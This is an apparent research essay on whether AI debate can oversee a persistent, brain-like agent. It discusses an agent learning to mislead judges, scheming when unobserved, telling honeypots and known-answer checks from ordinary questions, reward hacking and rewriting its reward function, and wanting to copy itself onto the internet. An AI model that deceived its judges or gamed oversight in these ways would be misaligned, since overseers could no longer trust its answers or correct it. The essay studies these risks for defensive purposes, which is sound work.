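*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, describes a similar danger in which a chain of models that judge each other can become more consistent while moving away from human judgement. If they all score fluent answers slightly higher than accurate ones, each link can strengthen the bias. Agreement between the judges would then be no evidence that their verdicts were right.

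Engels and colleagues calculate whether a chain is worthwhile. They use the standard formula for the chance that an overseer wins,

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the other side's lead in points. Every step of the chain has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for its steps. For example, suppose the most capable agent is 500 points ahead of the original judge in general ability, but the oversight game gives every judge a 200-point advantage. Direct oversight faces a lead of 300 and works 15% of the time. With one agent in between, each step faces a lead of only 50 and works 43% of the time, which gives 18% for both. With two agents in between, each step works 55% of the time, but all three work only 16% of the time. Without the 200-point advantage, adding a step would reduce the chance of success.

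Engels and colleagues estimate from their measurements that the best arrangement for debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a gap of 400 points, and less often across larger gaps. Debate did far better than their other three oversight games, which ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%, but a judge choosing between two sides at random would succeed about as often.

### Judging old debates again

Shankar and colleagues suggest that people who grade AI answers change their criteria after seeing a common mistake and then regrade earlier answers, as teachers sometimes do. Several of their participants wanted to do this. With a persistent agent, the old verdicts have already changed its value estimates, so the designers would have to correct those estimates as well.

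A reversed verdict is easy to correct for in the simplest case, where the agent keeps a running estimate of how well each type of argument does. After n more verdicts on the same type, an old verdict still contributes α(1 − α)ⁿ of its value to the estimate, where α is the learning rate. If α is 0.05 and the judge changes a win (1) from 20 verdicts ago to a loss (0), the estimate should fall by 0.05 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.018. For a win from 100 verdicts ago, it should fall by only 0.0003. Judging old debates again therefore has little effect on the estimates for arguments that the agent still uses often.

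Correcting old verdicts helps more with arguments that the agent has abandoned. If the agent stopped making a sound argument because an earlier judge disliked it, there are no newer verdicts on it to offset the old losses. Correcting those losses might lead the agent to try the argument again, but it would not recover what the agent would have learned from the debates it missed in the meantime.

Judging every old debate by today's standards also makes the latest version of the judge the only one that counts. Carroll and colleagues consider this the objective that leaves an agent most free to influence its judge. The new verdicts would retroactively reward an agent that had spent years winning the judge over. Keeping the old verdict beside the new one would at least show where the judge had changed.

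### What a safety case would need

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, for an AI that does research inside an AI company. It has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies available to them.
2. Debaters playing those strategies give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. This fraction won't rise past a set limit during deployment.
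4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm while its errors stay below that limit.

The third claim depends on debates continuing throughout deployment. Every answer and action is debated, and the system trains on the results at regular intervals. The interval has to be short enough that the system can't change much, or do much damage, before the next correction. If one bad decision could cost up to $1,000 and the system made 100 decisions between updates, the total loss could reach $100,000.

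A brain-like agent could learn from each verdict as soon as it arrives, but it might still be slow to correct its value estimate. If a verdict takes a day, the agent makes decisions for a day without it, and would then need many more verdicts to correct the estimate. The designers would have to count all the decisions made during that time.

Continued training also keeps the agent honest only if the judge continues to reward honesty. In the safety case, a model imitates human judges, and Buhl and colleagues require limits on the systematic errors of both the people and the model, since random errors should average out. They suggest measuring people's errors with trial debates in subjects like mathematics, where the answers are known, but acknowledge that the results might not carry over to other subjects. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to ensure.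 A test at the start wouldn't be enough for an agent that keeps learning, because the judge's errors have to stay within the limit on whatever the agent argues about years later.

The fourth claim relies on the system needing many bad actions to do serious harm. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, and would need ten bad actions to sabotage a research project. The chance of ten or more bad actions in one run is then about one in ten million. If drift raised the rate of bad actions to 1%, the chance would be 54%.

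Buhl and colleagues would also reset the agent and its data centre after each run, perhaps every 12 hours, so that it couldn't spread a plan over several runs. Resetting a persistent agent would erase the memory that makes it persistent. Without resets, even at the original error rate of 0.1%, the agent would average one bad action per run and could accumulate the ten it needed in about five days.

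## The argument that the agent will learn to win rather than to be right

As long as the judge decides correctly, an agent that wants to be right and an agent that wants to win behave in the same way. They part only when a false or misleading answer would do better with the judge. The argument that debate verdicts would produce an agent that wants to win has five premises:

1. The reward depends only on what the judge sees.
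2. Some false or misleading statements win.
3. The agent's world model learns to tell "this will win" from "this is true".
4. Where the two differ, value attaches to whatever predicts the reward.
5. A persistent agent can plan across many debates and learn one judge's habits.

The first four are enough for the conclusion, and the fifth makes the resulting agent harder to contain. Nobody has tested the argument on a brain-like agent. The experiments below trained language models, and the claims about a brain-like agent follow from its learning rules. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless they come from a named study.

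### Rewards that ignore motives

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that nearly every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist, and that any such function would eventually lead a brain-like AGI to scheme, meaning to act cooperative while looking for chances to do something terrible.

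A debate verdict is behaviorist because the judge sees only the transcript. The judge can punish a lie only if somebody catches it, so the agent loses reward every time it is caught lying but only some of the times it lies. Byrnes expects the agent's values to form around the more reliable pattern, so that it would learn to follow the rules except when it could get away with breaking them.

Byrnes had reached a similar view in 2021, when he set aside both human approval and debate as ways to train an AGI. Someone who helps people for the praise, and avoids deceiving them because they get angry when they find out, will happily deceive them once he has a plan that nobody could ever discover. Byrnes expected approval to produce this sort of motive unless the people giving it could check that the agent had done the right thing for the right reason, and he didn't know how they could. He expected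 debate to produce an agent that would try to win by any means, including hacking its opponent or the judge. He saw some hope that equally capable opponents would restrain each other, but thought this unreliable, since an agent that keeps having new ideas can surprise its opponent.

In 2025 he predicted that an AI would want to copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power there, because a powerful copy outside the laboratory would help with almost any goal. An agent could want to win debates without wanting any of this, so this section examines the weaker conclusion that the agent will prefer a misleading argument when that argument is more likely to win.

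### Whether the critic makes honesty pay

The argument holds only if false answers win more often than true ones in some class of cases that the agent can recognize. No judge is perfect, so some false answers will win, but that alone doesn't teach the agent to prefer them. If false answers win 30% of debates and true ones win 60%, the agent still gets more reward on average for true answers.

The critic is meant to eliminate such cases, and in Google DeepMind's experiment a frozen judge did hold up much better with a critic than without one. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Rohin Shah, who worked on MONA, objected more generally that AI systems helping an overseer don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically. He also complained that Byrnes seemed to assume that the dangerous AI had perfect abilities and that only the helpful ones had flaws.

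Byrnes now concedes that AI assistants might keep an equally capable agent from sliding far into deception, but he says his claim is about what the agent wants. Similarly, a small boy who gets a thrill from climbing hills and trees may sincerely want to go to outer space. Adults can easily stop him from taking a rocket, but to stop him from wanting to, they would have had to keep him off every hill and tree.

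The analogy works only if some lies win, because otherwise the verdicts would never teach the agent to like lying. Suppose that a true answer wins 60% of the time on every subject and a false one usually wins 30%, but that one debate in 20 is on a subject the critic knows badly, where a false answer wins 80%. An agent that was honest except on that subject would win 61% of its debates instead of 60%. By the statistical test used earlier for two openings, detecting the difference would take about 79 debates with each kind of answer on that subject, or more than ten months at ten debates a day overall. A short training run might end before the exception had much effect, but a persistent agent has the time. The critic also has time, and losing most of its debates on that subject gives it a strong reason to study the subject. The agent therefore gains only from exceptions that it finds faster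 than the critic closes them.

Another commenter on the post suggested a remedy from statistics: lowering each score in proportion to its uncertainty. Suppose the judge gives an unfamiliar argument 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a familiar one 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the designers subtract five standard deviations, the unfamiliar argument gets 0.3 and the familiar one 0.5. The agent then has a reason to use arguments that the judge handles well, and to help the judge investigate new ones until the uncertainty falls. This would help with judges who recognize when they can't evaluate an argument well, but not with a judge who is completely convinced by a lie, because there would be no uncertainty to subtract.

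### Evaluators who accepted wrong answers

The best-known evidence that training can favour misleading answers comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally trains a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then trains a language model on the reward model's scores. In the paper's experiments, no critic challenged the language models' answers. One model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which the team chose because human evaluators also tended to try only a few simple tests.

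People then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes to check an answer against the story, or ten minutes to test a program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
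| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. The story model had learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively, and the other model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the evaluators' tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the set-up. The reward models scored arguments about the stories without access to the stories. The language model saw only the beginning of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases wasn't enough to answer the question. The language model could therefore hardly learn to be right, and the reward models couldn't have rewarded it for doing so. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever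 the question.

They then repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, gave both models the full text, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model learned so little, but the fall in accuracy seems to have depended on something else as well, perhaps the older model. They didn't repeat the human study or correct the other two experiments, although about a third of the programming problems had also lost part of their text. They also don't dispute that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

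So the 2024 figures are poor evidence about ordinary training, but they still give a fair picture of what happens when whoever gives the reward can't check the claims. When the story was available, telling the truth was an easier way to get reward than sounding right. Many debates would fall in between, with a judge who can check some of the evidence and must trust the rest.

### Telling a win from the truth

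A brain-like agent would learn about winning and about truth from different observations. It learns from the verdict that the judge accepted road salt as the cause of the cracks, and it may later learn from a laboratory test that the cause was something else. Its world model has to represent what the judge accepts separately from what is true in order to predict both verdicts and test results.

The agent might still act on the rule "argue honestly", because it is shorter than "argue honestly unless the judge won't notice" and learning systems often favour simple rules. Byrnes replies with the example of Pac-Man, where touching a ghost is bad except when the ghosts turn blue. Today's game-playing programs can learn exceptions like that, so a much more capable agent could surely learn when a lie is safe. A preference for simplicity can decide between the two rules only when the evidence doesn't,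 and each new verdict adds evidence. This seems right for exceptions that come up every week, but if a lie is safe in only one debate in ten thousand, the simple rule could last for years.

There is little direct evidence on whether language models separate winning from being right. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a secret signal, but it did no better than chance at detecting misleading answers in their own experiment. One possible reason is that the model didn't know those answers were wrong, since a model that has seen only the beginning of a story often can't tell.

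### Whether the reward becomes the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, argues that agents trained on reward will not generally end up wanting reward. Turner describes reward as strengthening the thinking that led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is thinking about rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens that thinking. When the robot later discovers that the button causes the reward, it has no motive to seize the button, because its thoughts about the button have never been rewarded.

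Some people reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that reach red things as much as it favours agents that want reward.

His answer works against the idea that a debating agent will want the verdict signal itself. It doesn't rescue honesty, because persuading the judge always goes with the reward and being right only usually does. The agent could come to want any of three things:

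| What the agent wants | When a false answer would win | When it could secretly edit the record of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| To be right | Gives the true answer | Leaves the record alone |
| To persuade the judge | Gives the false answer | Leaves the record alone, since editing it persuades nobody |
| To have wins on record | Gives the false answer | Edits the record |

Turner's essay is about the last row, but the argument about debate depends only on the middle one. He has since drawn much the same distinction, between an AI that pursues the reward signal and one that finds unintended ways to do well at its task. He thinks people have observed almost entirely the second kind of behavior in language models. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic nudged a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also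 considers reward-seeking somewhat more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a world model to plan with. A brain-like agent has value estimates whose only function is to predict reward, so the essay's reasoning may only partly apply to it. But Byrnes nearly agrees with the essay. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he expects such an agent to want reward the way people want to feel good, as one desire among others. If the agent always saw the judge reach for a button just before the reward, it might well come to want the button pressed, so designers should give no visible sign that a verdict is coming.

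How fast value moves from being right to being persuasive depends partly on how often answers are one but not the other. Suppose the agent scores an answer by adding one number if it is true and another if it is persuasive, and both numbers start at 0.45. Answers that are both true and persuasive win 90% of the time. One answer in 20 is persuasive but false, and these also win 90% of the time. Another one in 20 is true but unpersuasive, and these win 10% of the time. Only these last two kinds of answer can separate the two numbers. In the long run, the number for truth settles at about 0.05 and the number for persuasiveness at about 0.85.

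With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between them reaches half its final size in about 140 debates, or two weeks at ten debates a day. If mismatches were ten times rarer, the final gap would be the same, but getting halfway there would take about 1,400 debates, or 20 weeks. A better judge and critic slow the gap's growth by making mismatches rarer, but they would have to eliminate mismatches altogether to change the final gap in an agent that never stops learning.

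Variety in the agent's work may strengthen the pull towards winning, but it should also strengthen the pull towards being right. *Physics of RL*, which works through a mathematical toy model, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Knowing about chloride helps only in debates about corrosion, whereas asking "what does this judge want?" helps in every debate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is natural to expect because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. But asking "what is true?" also helps in every subject, so variety should favour both questions over narrow habits without favouring one over the other.

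### Whether early honesty would last

The agent might become honest early, while it was too weak to fool anyone, and then protect its honesty. Turner thinks intelligent agents would generally protect their values, because they judge a change to their values by the values they already have. The robot would leave the reward button alone so that it would keep clearing up rubbish, much as people avoid addictive drugs. Byrnes's "finders keepers" rule would also help if honesty was the first thing to predict the reward.

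Neither kind of protection is complete. The "finders keepers" rule protects honesty only as long as honesty predicts the verdicts, and each mismatch produces a new error. Avoiding temptation is also harder with thoughts than with drugs. Byrnes imagines an agent that gets reward for saying things it believes. Eventually it says something it is only 95% sure of and gets the same reward, then something it is 90% sure of, and no step is an obvious temptation to avoid. He also doubts that the agent would ever have good motives and the ability to guard them at the same time, because the small rewards for flattery and omission would start on the first day.

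Debate adds its own difficulty because the critic's job is to attack a proposal even when it is correct. An honest critic could concede, but DeepMind's critic models almost stopped conceding. An agent that plays both roles would therefore regularly practice arguing against what it believes and be rewarded for doing it well.

An agent that did manage to protect its values could cause trouble too. Byrnes points out that people don't mind if their favourite ice cream changes from chocolate to strawberry, but would mind very much if something made them stop loving their children. An agent that felt about its values as people do about loving their children would have a reason to sabotage its own learning, whether the values were good or bad. Designers who rely on the agent to defend its honesty have to be right about what it values when it starts defending those values.

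### People raised on approval

Children learn from praise and scolding, which also depend on what adults can see, yet many grow up to value honesty for its own sake. If people can come to value honesty this way, an agent might too.

Byrnes answers that people aren't motivated by approval alone. He thinks the parts of the brain's reward function behind morality, rule-following and self-image respond to a crude reading of the person's own thoughts, so they aren't behaviorist. Someone who tells a lie that nobody will ever discover can still feel bad at the thought of being a liar, and on his account this feeling is a real penalty that affects what the person learns. An agent whose only reward is the verdict would get no such penalty. If so, human honesty is evidence of what approval can do when combined with these parts of the reward function, but it is little evidence of what approval can do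 by itself.

This depends on an unconfirmed theory of the brain. If the theory is right, designers might build something similar, such as a Thought Assessor for "I believe what I am saying", and add its score to the verdict. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the agent could then learn to fake the internal sign of sincerity, just as it might otherwise learn to fake sincerity to a judge. Byrnes partly agreed and pointed out that at least one non-behaviorist reward, the one for curiosity, makes an AGI harder to align. Reading the agent's thoughts would make the judge's blind spots matter less, but the system that reads them would have blind spots too.

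### Planning across debates

An agent that cared only about the current debate could still lie, but it wouldn't lose one debate to learn something useful for the next hundred, or try to change the judge. Shah doubts that training would produce such long-range plans, because any reward covers what the AI did over a limited period. The AI should therefore favour sneaky behaviour only if it increases the reward within that period, which is short today.

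Byrnes agrees with Shah about much of current training but not about brain-like agents, which judge a plan by how good its imagined results seem. He sees no fixed link between how far ahead a person can plan and how long their past rewards took to arrive. For example, his ten-year-old son has a 30-year career plan. Shah's point still partly applies to an agent whose value estimates discount the future steeply, though such an agent would be poor at long projects.

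Designers can rotate judges so that the agent gains less from exploiting any one judge's habits. Suppose a trick adds 20 percentage points to the agent's win rate before one judge and nothing before the others. If each debate goes to a judge drawn at random from 20, and the agent doesn't know which, the trick adds one point on average. Rotation doesn't protect against weaknesses that all 20 judges share, such as a liking for confident wording.

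### Where today's language models differ

The reward in language-model training is almost always behaviorist, so the first premise holds for today's models. The reading experiments show that the second holds for some judges but not others. The premise about planning across debates fails for the models that researchers have trained on verdicts, because those models kept no memory from one debate to the next. It is unclear whether they separate winning from truth internally.

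The premise that an agent comes to value whatever predicts reward is partly true. DeepMind's proposers learned to impersonate the judge when there was no critic. But Byrnes argues that RLHF is too weak to turn a language model into a dangerous planner, because the model gets nearly all its abilities from predicting text beforehand. If developers push RLHF too hard, the model typically produces harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over, so they limit how far RLHF can change the weights. The same limit on a brain-like agent would stop it from learning anything impressive.

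He is less sure about reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Models trained this way have often lied and cheated, and he expects more such training to dilute whatever good behaviour they picked up from text. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a 2025 report by Anthropic that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during training went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Debaters that learn to fool a judge may likewise misbehave in later work that involves no debates.

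### Questions with known answers

Designers can undermine the argument's first premise by mixing in questions whose answers they already know and rewarding the correct answer to those questions, whatever the judge decides. The reward then no longer depends only on what the judge sees.

Suppose a false answer wins 60% of ordinary debates and a true one 50%. If the known answer decides a share k of all debates, the average rewards are:

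true answer: k + 0.5(1 − k)

false answer: 0.6(1 − k)

The true answer earns more when k is greater than 0.1(1 − k), which means when k is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. In general, if a false answer wins ordinary debates more often than a true one by a margin d, honesty pays when

k > d / (1 + d)

Even if the judge always chose the false answer (d = 1), known answers would have to decide only a little over half the debates.

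This assumes that the agent knows the truth. More often it has to choose between the answer it believes and the answer that sounds best. If the first is right 80% of the time and the second 30%, the first earns only 0.5 more on average on questions with known answers, and the share of such questions has to rise to about 17%. Designers could also increase the reward on these questions. In the original example, a share of 1% would be enough if a correct answer earned 10 instead of 1, though such rare and large rewards would make the agent's learning much noisier.

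These figures depend on the agent being unable to tell questions with known answers from ordinary ones. Suppose 20% of questions have known answers, which is well above the threshold, but 80% of those are tidy, compared with 20% of ordinary questions. Then only about 6% of untidy questions have known answers, so false answers to them earn more reward than honest ones. The agent earns the most reward by answering tidy questions honestly and giving persuasive falsehoods for the rest, which include four-fifths of the ordinary debates.

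Write L for how common a question's appearance is among known questions, divided by how common it is among ordinary ones. For untidy questions, L is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Honesty pays on questions with that appearance when

L × k / (1 − k) > d

| L | Share of known answers needed when d is 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 9% |
| 0.25 | 29% |
| 0.05 | 67% |
| 0 (the agent can always tell) | No share is enough |

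The designers may not notice when this goes wrong. An agent that gets better at spotting known questions will answer more of them correctly, so its test results will improve while it becomes less honest on other questions. A persistent agent could spend years learning what distinguishes known questions from the rest.

It would be better to choose which questions to investigate after the agent has committed to its answers. The designers could pick some debates at random and pay for an independent investigation to settle them. When the agent answers, it can't tell from the question whether an investigation will follow, so L is 1 for every question that somebody could settle. The investigation also has to be thorough. In the 2024 experiment, the two easiest tests weren't enough to teach a model to write correct programs.

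Nobody can settle some questions, including many of those that debate is meant for. If the agent can recognize these questions, L is 0, and no number of investigations into other questions will make honesty the better-rewarded choice on these. The hope is that an agent that learned to value being right on other questions would still value it on these.

Byrnes gives a reason to doubt this in his discussion of honeypots, fake opportunities to misbehave that developers set up to catch an AI. A prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished several times learns which attempts fail, but he still wants to escape. If a riot leaves the gates open and a bus is waiting outside, he gets on the bus. Similarly, an agent that lost reward for lying about a known question might learn only that this question wasn't safe to lie about.

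The prisoner wanted to be free before he saw a guard, but an agent that met questions with known answers from the start, before it could tell them from others, would have no earlier preference for winning. Being right would be its best predictor of reward, so the "finders keepers" rule would favour honesty for a while. On questions nobody can settle, verdicts would still reward persuasion. The designers would have to leave those debates out of the agent's reward or accept that its preference for truth would slowly weaken there.

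## Whether arguing to win changes what the agent believes

An agent that has learned to win debates can say false things with or without believing them. Suppose the bridge adviser tells the judge that road salt almost certainly caused the cracks. In speech distortion, its world model gives salt a 40% chance of being the cause, but the adviser overstates the chance because confident claims win. In belief distortion, years of arguing for salt have raised the figure in its world model to 90%, and the adviser believes what it says.

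An agent that distorts only what it says in debates could produce the same transcripts as one whose beliefs are distorted, but their repairs would differ. The first still knows to weigh the lorries when it plans the work, while the second spends the budget on corrosion and gives the same wrong answer to an engineer who asks in private.

The argument that the agent will learn to win assumes speech distortion, because an agent has to know the truth to know when a lie is safe. Nobody has looked for either kind of distortion in an agent that learned from verdicts for years. The closest evidence comes from people, the only brain-like learners that researchers can watch competing to win arguments. The mechanism described next is derived from the learning rules and uses invented numbers, while all the measurements after it come from people.

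### How a reward for winning could reach the world model

A brain-like agent's world model learns from the difference between what it predicted and what happened, whether or not the agent wanted that outcome. Debate verdicts can still influence what the world model learns from, because they train the agent's value estimates, which help decide which thoughts it keeps, which documents it opens and what it measures next. If learning about reward were completely separate from learning about the world, verdicts could change what the agent said without changing what it believed.

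Suppose there are ten equally good reports on the bridge, five pointing to salt and five to lorries, and each doubles the odds of the cause it supports. An agent that started at 50% and read all ten would stay at 50%. An agent preparing the case for salt expects more reward from the salt reports, so it reads four of those and one lorry report. Its odds on salt rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. It has weighed each report correctly, but it hasn't allowed for how it chose them. It could correct for this if it remembered skipping four lorry reports, but the verdicts don't reward it for doing so.

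The same thing can happen without documents. The thought "the lorries were overweight" lowers the agent's expected verdict, so the agent may drop the thought before working out what follows from it.

Winning a debate can make an agent more confident in a mistaken belief. If an agent is 70% sure of the salt explanation and thinks the judge is right 80% of the time, it should be about 90% sure after a win. That increase is reasonable if the judge weighed the evidence, but not if the agent won through confident wording. An agent that doesn't account for why it won will treat its own persuasiveness as evidence about the bridge.

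Inspections push the other way. Suppose salt causes half of all cracks like these, and write b for the share that the agent believes salt causes. The agent always argues for salt, and each debate moves b a fraction β of the way towards 1. Each inspection moves b, on average, a fraction α of the way towards 0.5. With m debates for every inspection, b settles at about

b = (mβ + 0.5α) / (mβ + α)

If β is 0.01 and α is 0.1, b settles at about 55% with one debate per inspection, 75% with ten and 95% with a hundred. Even a weak pull from arguing can therefore outweigh inspections when they are rare, as they are for the questions debate is meant to settle.

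An agent that argued both sides equally often would be pushed toward each, so the bias should mostly cancel. Even an agent that argued only for salt would have a reason to learn the case for lorries, because the critic would present it. But knowing the opposing arguments may not remove the bias, since it doesn't seem to in people.

### Debaters who bet on the facts

Debating competitions are a good test because the organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without research, and each debate lasted about an hour. Before and after the debate, they estimated how likely it was that certain factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement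 was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. More accurate estimates improved the debaters' chance of a cash prize, so they had a reason to report what they really believed.

Just before they spoke, debaters thought statements favouring their side were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did (0.26 standard deviations). They also thought teams arguing their side in other rooms were 5.9 points more likely to win (0.23 standard deviations). After the debate, the gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points and the gap in predictions about who would win was 7.9 points, neither clearly different from before. The factual gap was still 80% of its post-debate size at the end of the preliminary rounds on the second day, although the debaters had argued about other subjects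 in between.

Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. The factual gap was about 10 points for less experienced debaters and 4 points for more experienced ones, but experience didn't reduce debaters' overconfidence in their own side. At the online competitions, adjudicators who were asked to predict the bias overestimated it by about a third for factual beliefs, so people in the debating world evidently know about this bias and still have it.

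The debaters had looked nothing up, so new evidence can't explain the gaps before the debate. But they had thought of, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. This supports the idea that selective thinking can change beliefs, but something else must have caused most of the factual shift. After hearing the other side at the online competitions, debaters could list an average of 3.5 opposing arguments, up from 2.8 before the debate, yet the gaps remained.

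The bias also seemed to lower debaters' chance of winning the prize only slightly. They had about a 65% chance, compared with 69% for adjudicators, who answered the same questions without having a side. These debaters got a new motion and a random side each round, whereas a persistent agent might defend the same kind of answer for years, so its beliefs could move much further. But the agent might also be better at correcting for the way it chose its evidence, since designers could let it keep a complete record of its searches.

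### Bargainers and lawyers

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which people bargained over a lawsuit about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Some learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others only afterwards. Both groups then judged what settlement would be fair and predicted what the judge would award.

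Learning their side first drove the two bargainers further apart, by 1.09 standard deviations on fairness and 0.93 on the judge's award. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and found effects in the same direction, of 0.65 and 0.39. These smaller figures are probably a better guide. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. That is closer to dropping the thought about overweight lorries before working out what follows from it than to the example of the ten reports, where the agent weighed each report correctly and went wrong only in choosing which ones to read.

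The experiment suggests letting an agent with assigned sides study the question before telling it which side to argue. This precaution is less useful for a proposer that chooses its own answer, or for an agent that has argued about the same topic many times and starts reading with a preference. The bargainers were also parties to the dispute who stood to gain from a good settlement, so they resemble a debater with a stake in the outcome more than a hired advocate.

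In Spamann (2024), law students who had to argue one side of a case made biased predictions about the outcome within 40 minutes of getting their roles. Reminding them that prediction requires a more neutral perspective didn't reduce the bias. An instruction to "be objective" may not reduce an artificial agent's bias much either.

Just expecting to argue a side can be enough to change what a person believes. *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments with 3,104 people. In one, everybody read that a man called Harrison was innocent of embezzlement. Some expected to play his prosecutor in a game, while others learned the same rules but knew they would never play. They then read about good and bad things Harrison had done and said which ones reflected his "true self". Those who had only learned the rules attributed 69%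 of the good deeds and 46% of the bad ones to his true self. Those who expected to prosecute him attributed 52% of the good deeds and 61% of the bad ones to it.

Professional lawyers showed the bias too. In two experiments with 200 lawyers each, participants imagined representing either a chemical company or the former employee it was suing. In the second experiment, those who correctly guessed whether the employee had stolen trade secrets could enter a lottery for $200.

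| Lawyers' imagined client | Good deeds attributed to the employee's true self (of 5) | Bad deeds attributed to it (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, no prize for accuracy | 3.36 | 2.42 |
| Company, no prize for accuracy | 2.49 | 3.17 |
| Employee, prize for accuracy | 2.97 | 3.11 |
| Company, prize for accuracy | 2.36 | 3.21 |

The difference between the two groups of lawyers was less than half as large in the experiment with the prize. The prize may not be the reason, because the experiments also described the case differently. The prize also rewarded guesses about the theft, not judgements of character. Melnikoff and Strohminger also found shifts in beliefs about guilt and punishment, which matter more to a court. In the study's *Reporting Summary* (2020), Melnikoff limits the conclusions to Americans and notes that the analysis excluded the 16% of respondents who failed attention checks.

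Judgements about somebody's true self are easily biased because no observation can prove them wrong. The results therefore apply more to what an agent might come to believe about a person's motives than to what it might come to believe about something measurable, such as chloride in steel.

Beliefs may also become distorted without selective search. Melnikoff and Strohminger later proposed that people treat their own emotional reactions as evidence, as Borghi and Shankar (2025) explain in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*. If good news about Harrison feels unexpectedly bad to his prosecutor, the prosecutor treats that feeling as evidence against him. A brain-like agent could make the same mistake if it used reward prediction errors as evidence about the outside world when updating its world model. Designers might be able to prevent this by controlling what the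 world model learns from those signals, but the agent would still need some information about its own values to predict its own behaviour.

### Why people persuade themselves

Whether an artificial agent would share these biases depends partly on why people have them. One theory, from the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers, is that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, because speakers who believe what they say don't have to hide signs of nervousness. The blog post *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020) describes an experiment that fits this theory. People became more confident about their performance on an intellectual test when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others they had done well, and confidence made them more persuasive. There was also weak evidence that speakers at the debating competitions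 scored slightly higher when their beliefs already fit their assigned side.

A debater that communicates only in text has no voice or face that could reveal insincerity, so it would gain less from believing its own claims. Its designers could accidentally restore the incentive by adding a Thought Assessor for "I believe what I am saying" to its reward. The agent could then earn more by saying what it believes or by coming to believe what it says, so rewarding sincerity alone could lead it to distort its beliefs instead of its speech.

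Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer another explanation in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). They argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments and evaluating other people's. People naturally look for arguments that support their own side, and they persuade themselves as a by-product. The theory also helps explain why groups often solve logic puzzles that most of their members can't solve alone, since members challenge each other's biases. This is encouraging for debate, as long as somebody in the exchange evaluates the arguments fairly.

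Critics object that people also reason to plan and to imagine what might happen, as the psychologist Jonathan Evans argued in a reply titled *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*. The dispute affects what we should expect from an artificial agent. If the bias comes from brain machinery that evolved for arguing, an agent without that machinery might escape it. But an agent that learned from verdicts could develop the bias from scratch if it comes from searching for whatever brings reward. The agent's other work would partly counteract the bias, because bad beliefs about corrosion lead to bad repairs.

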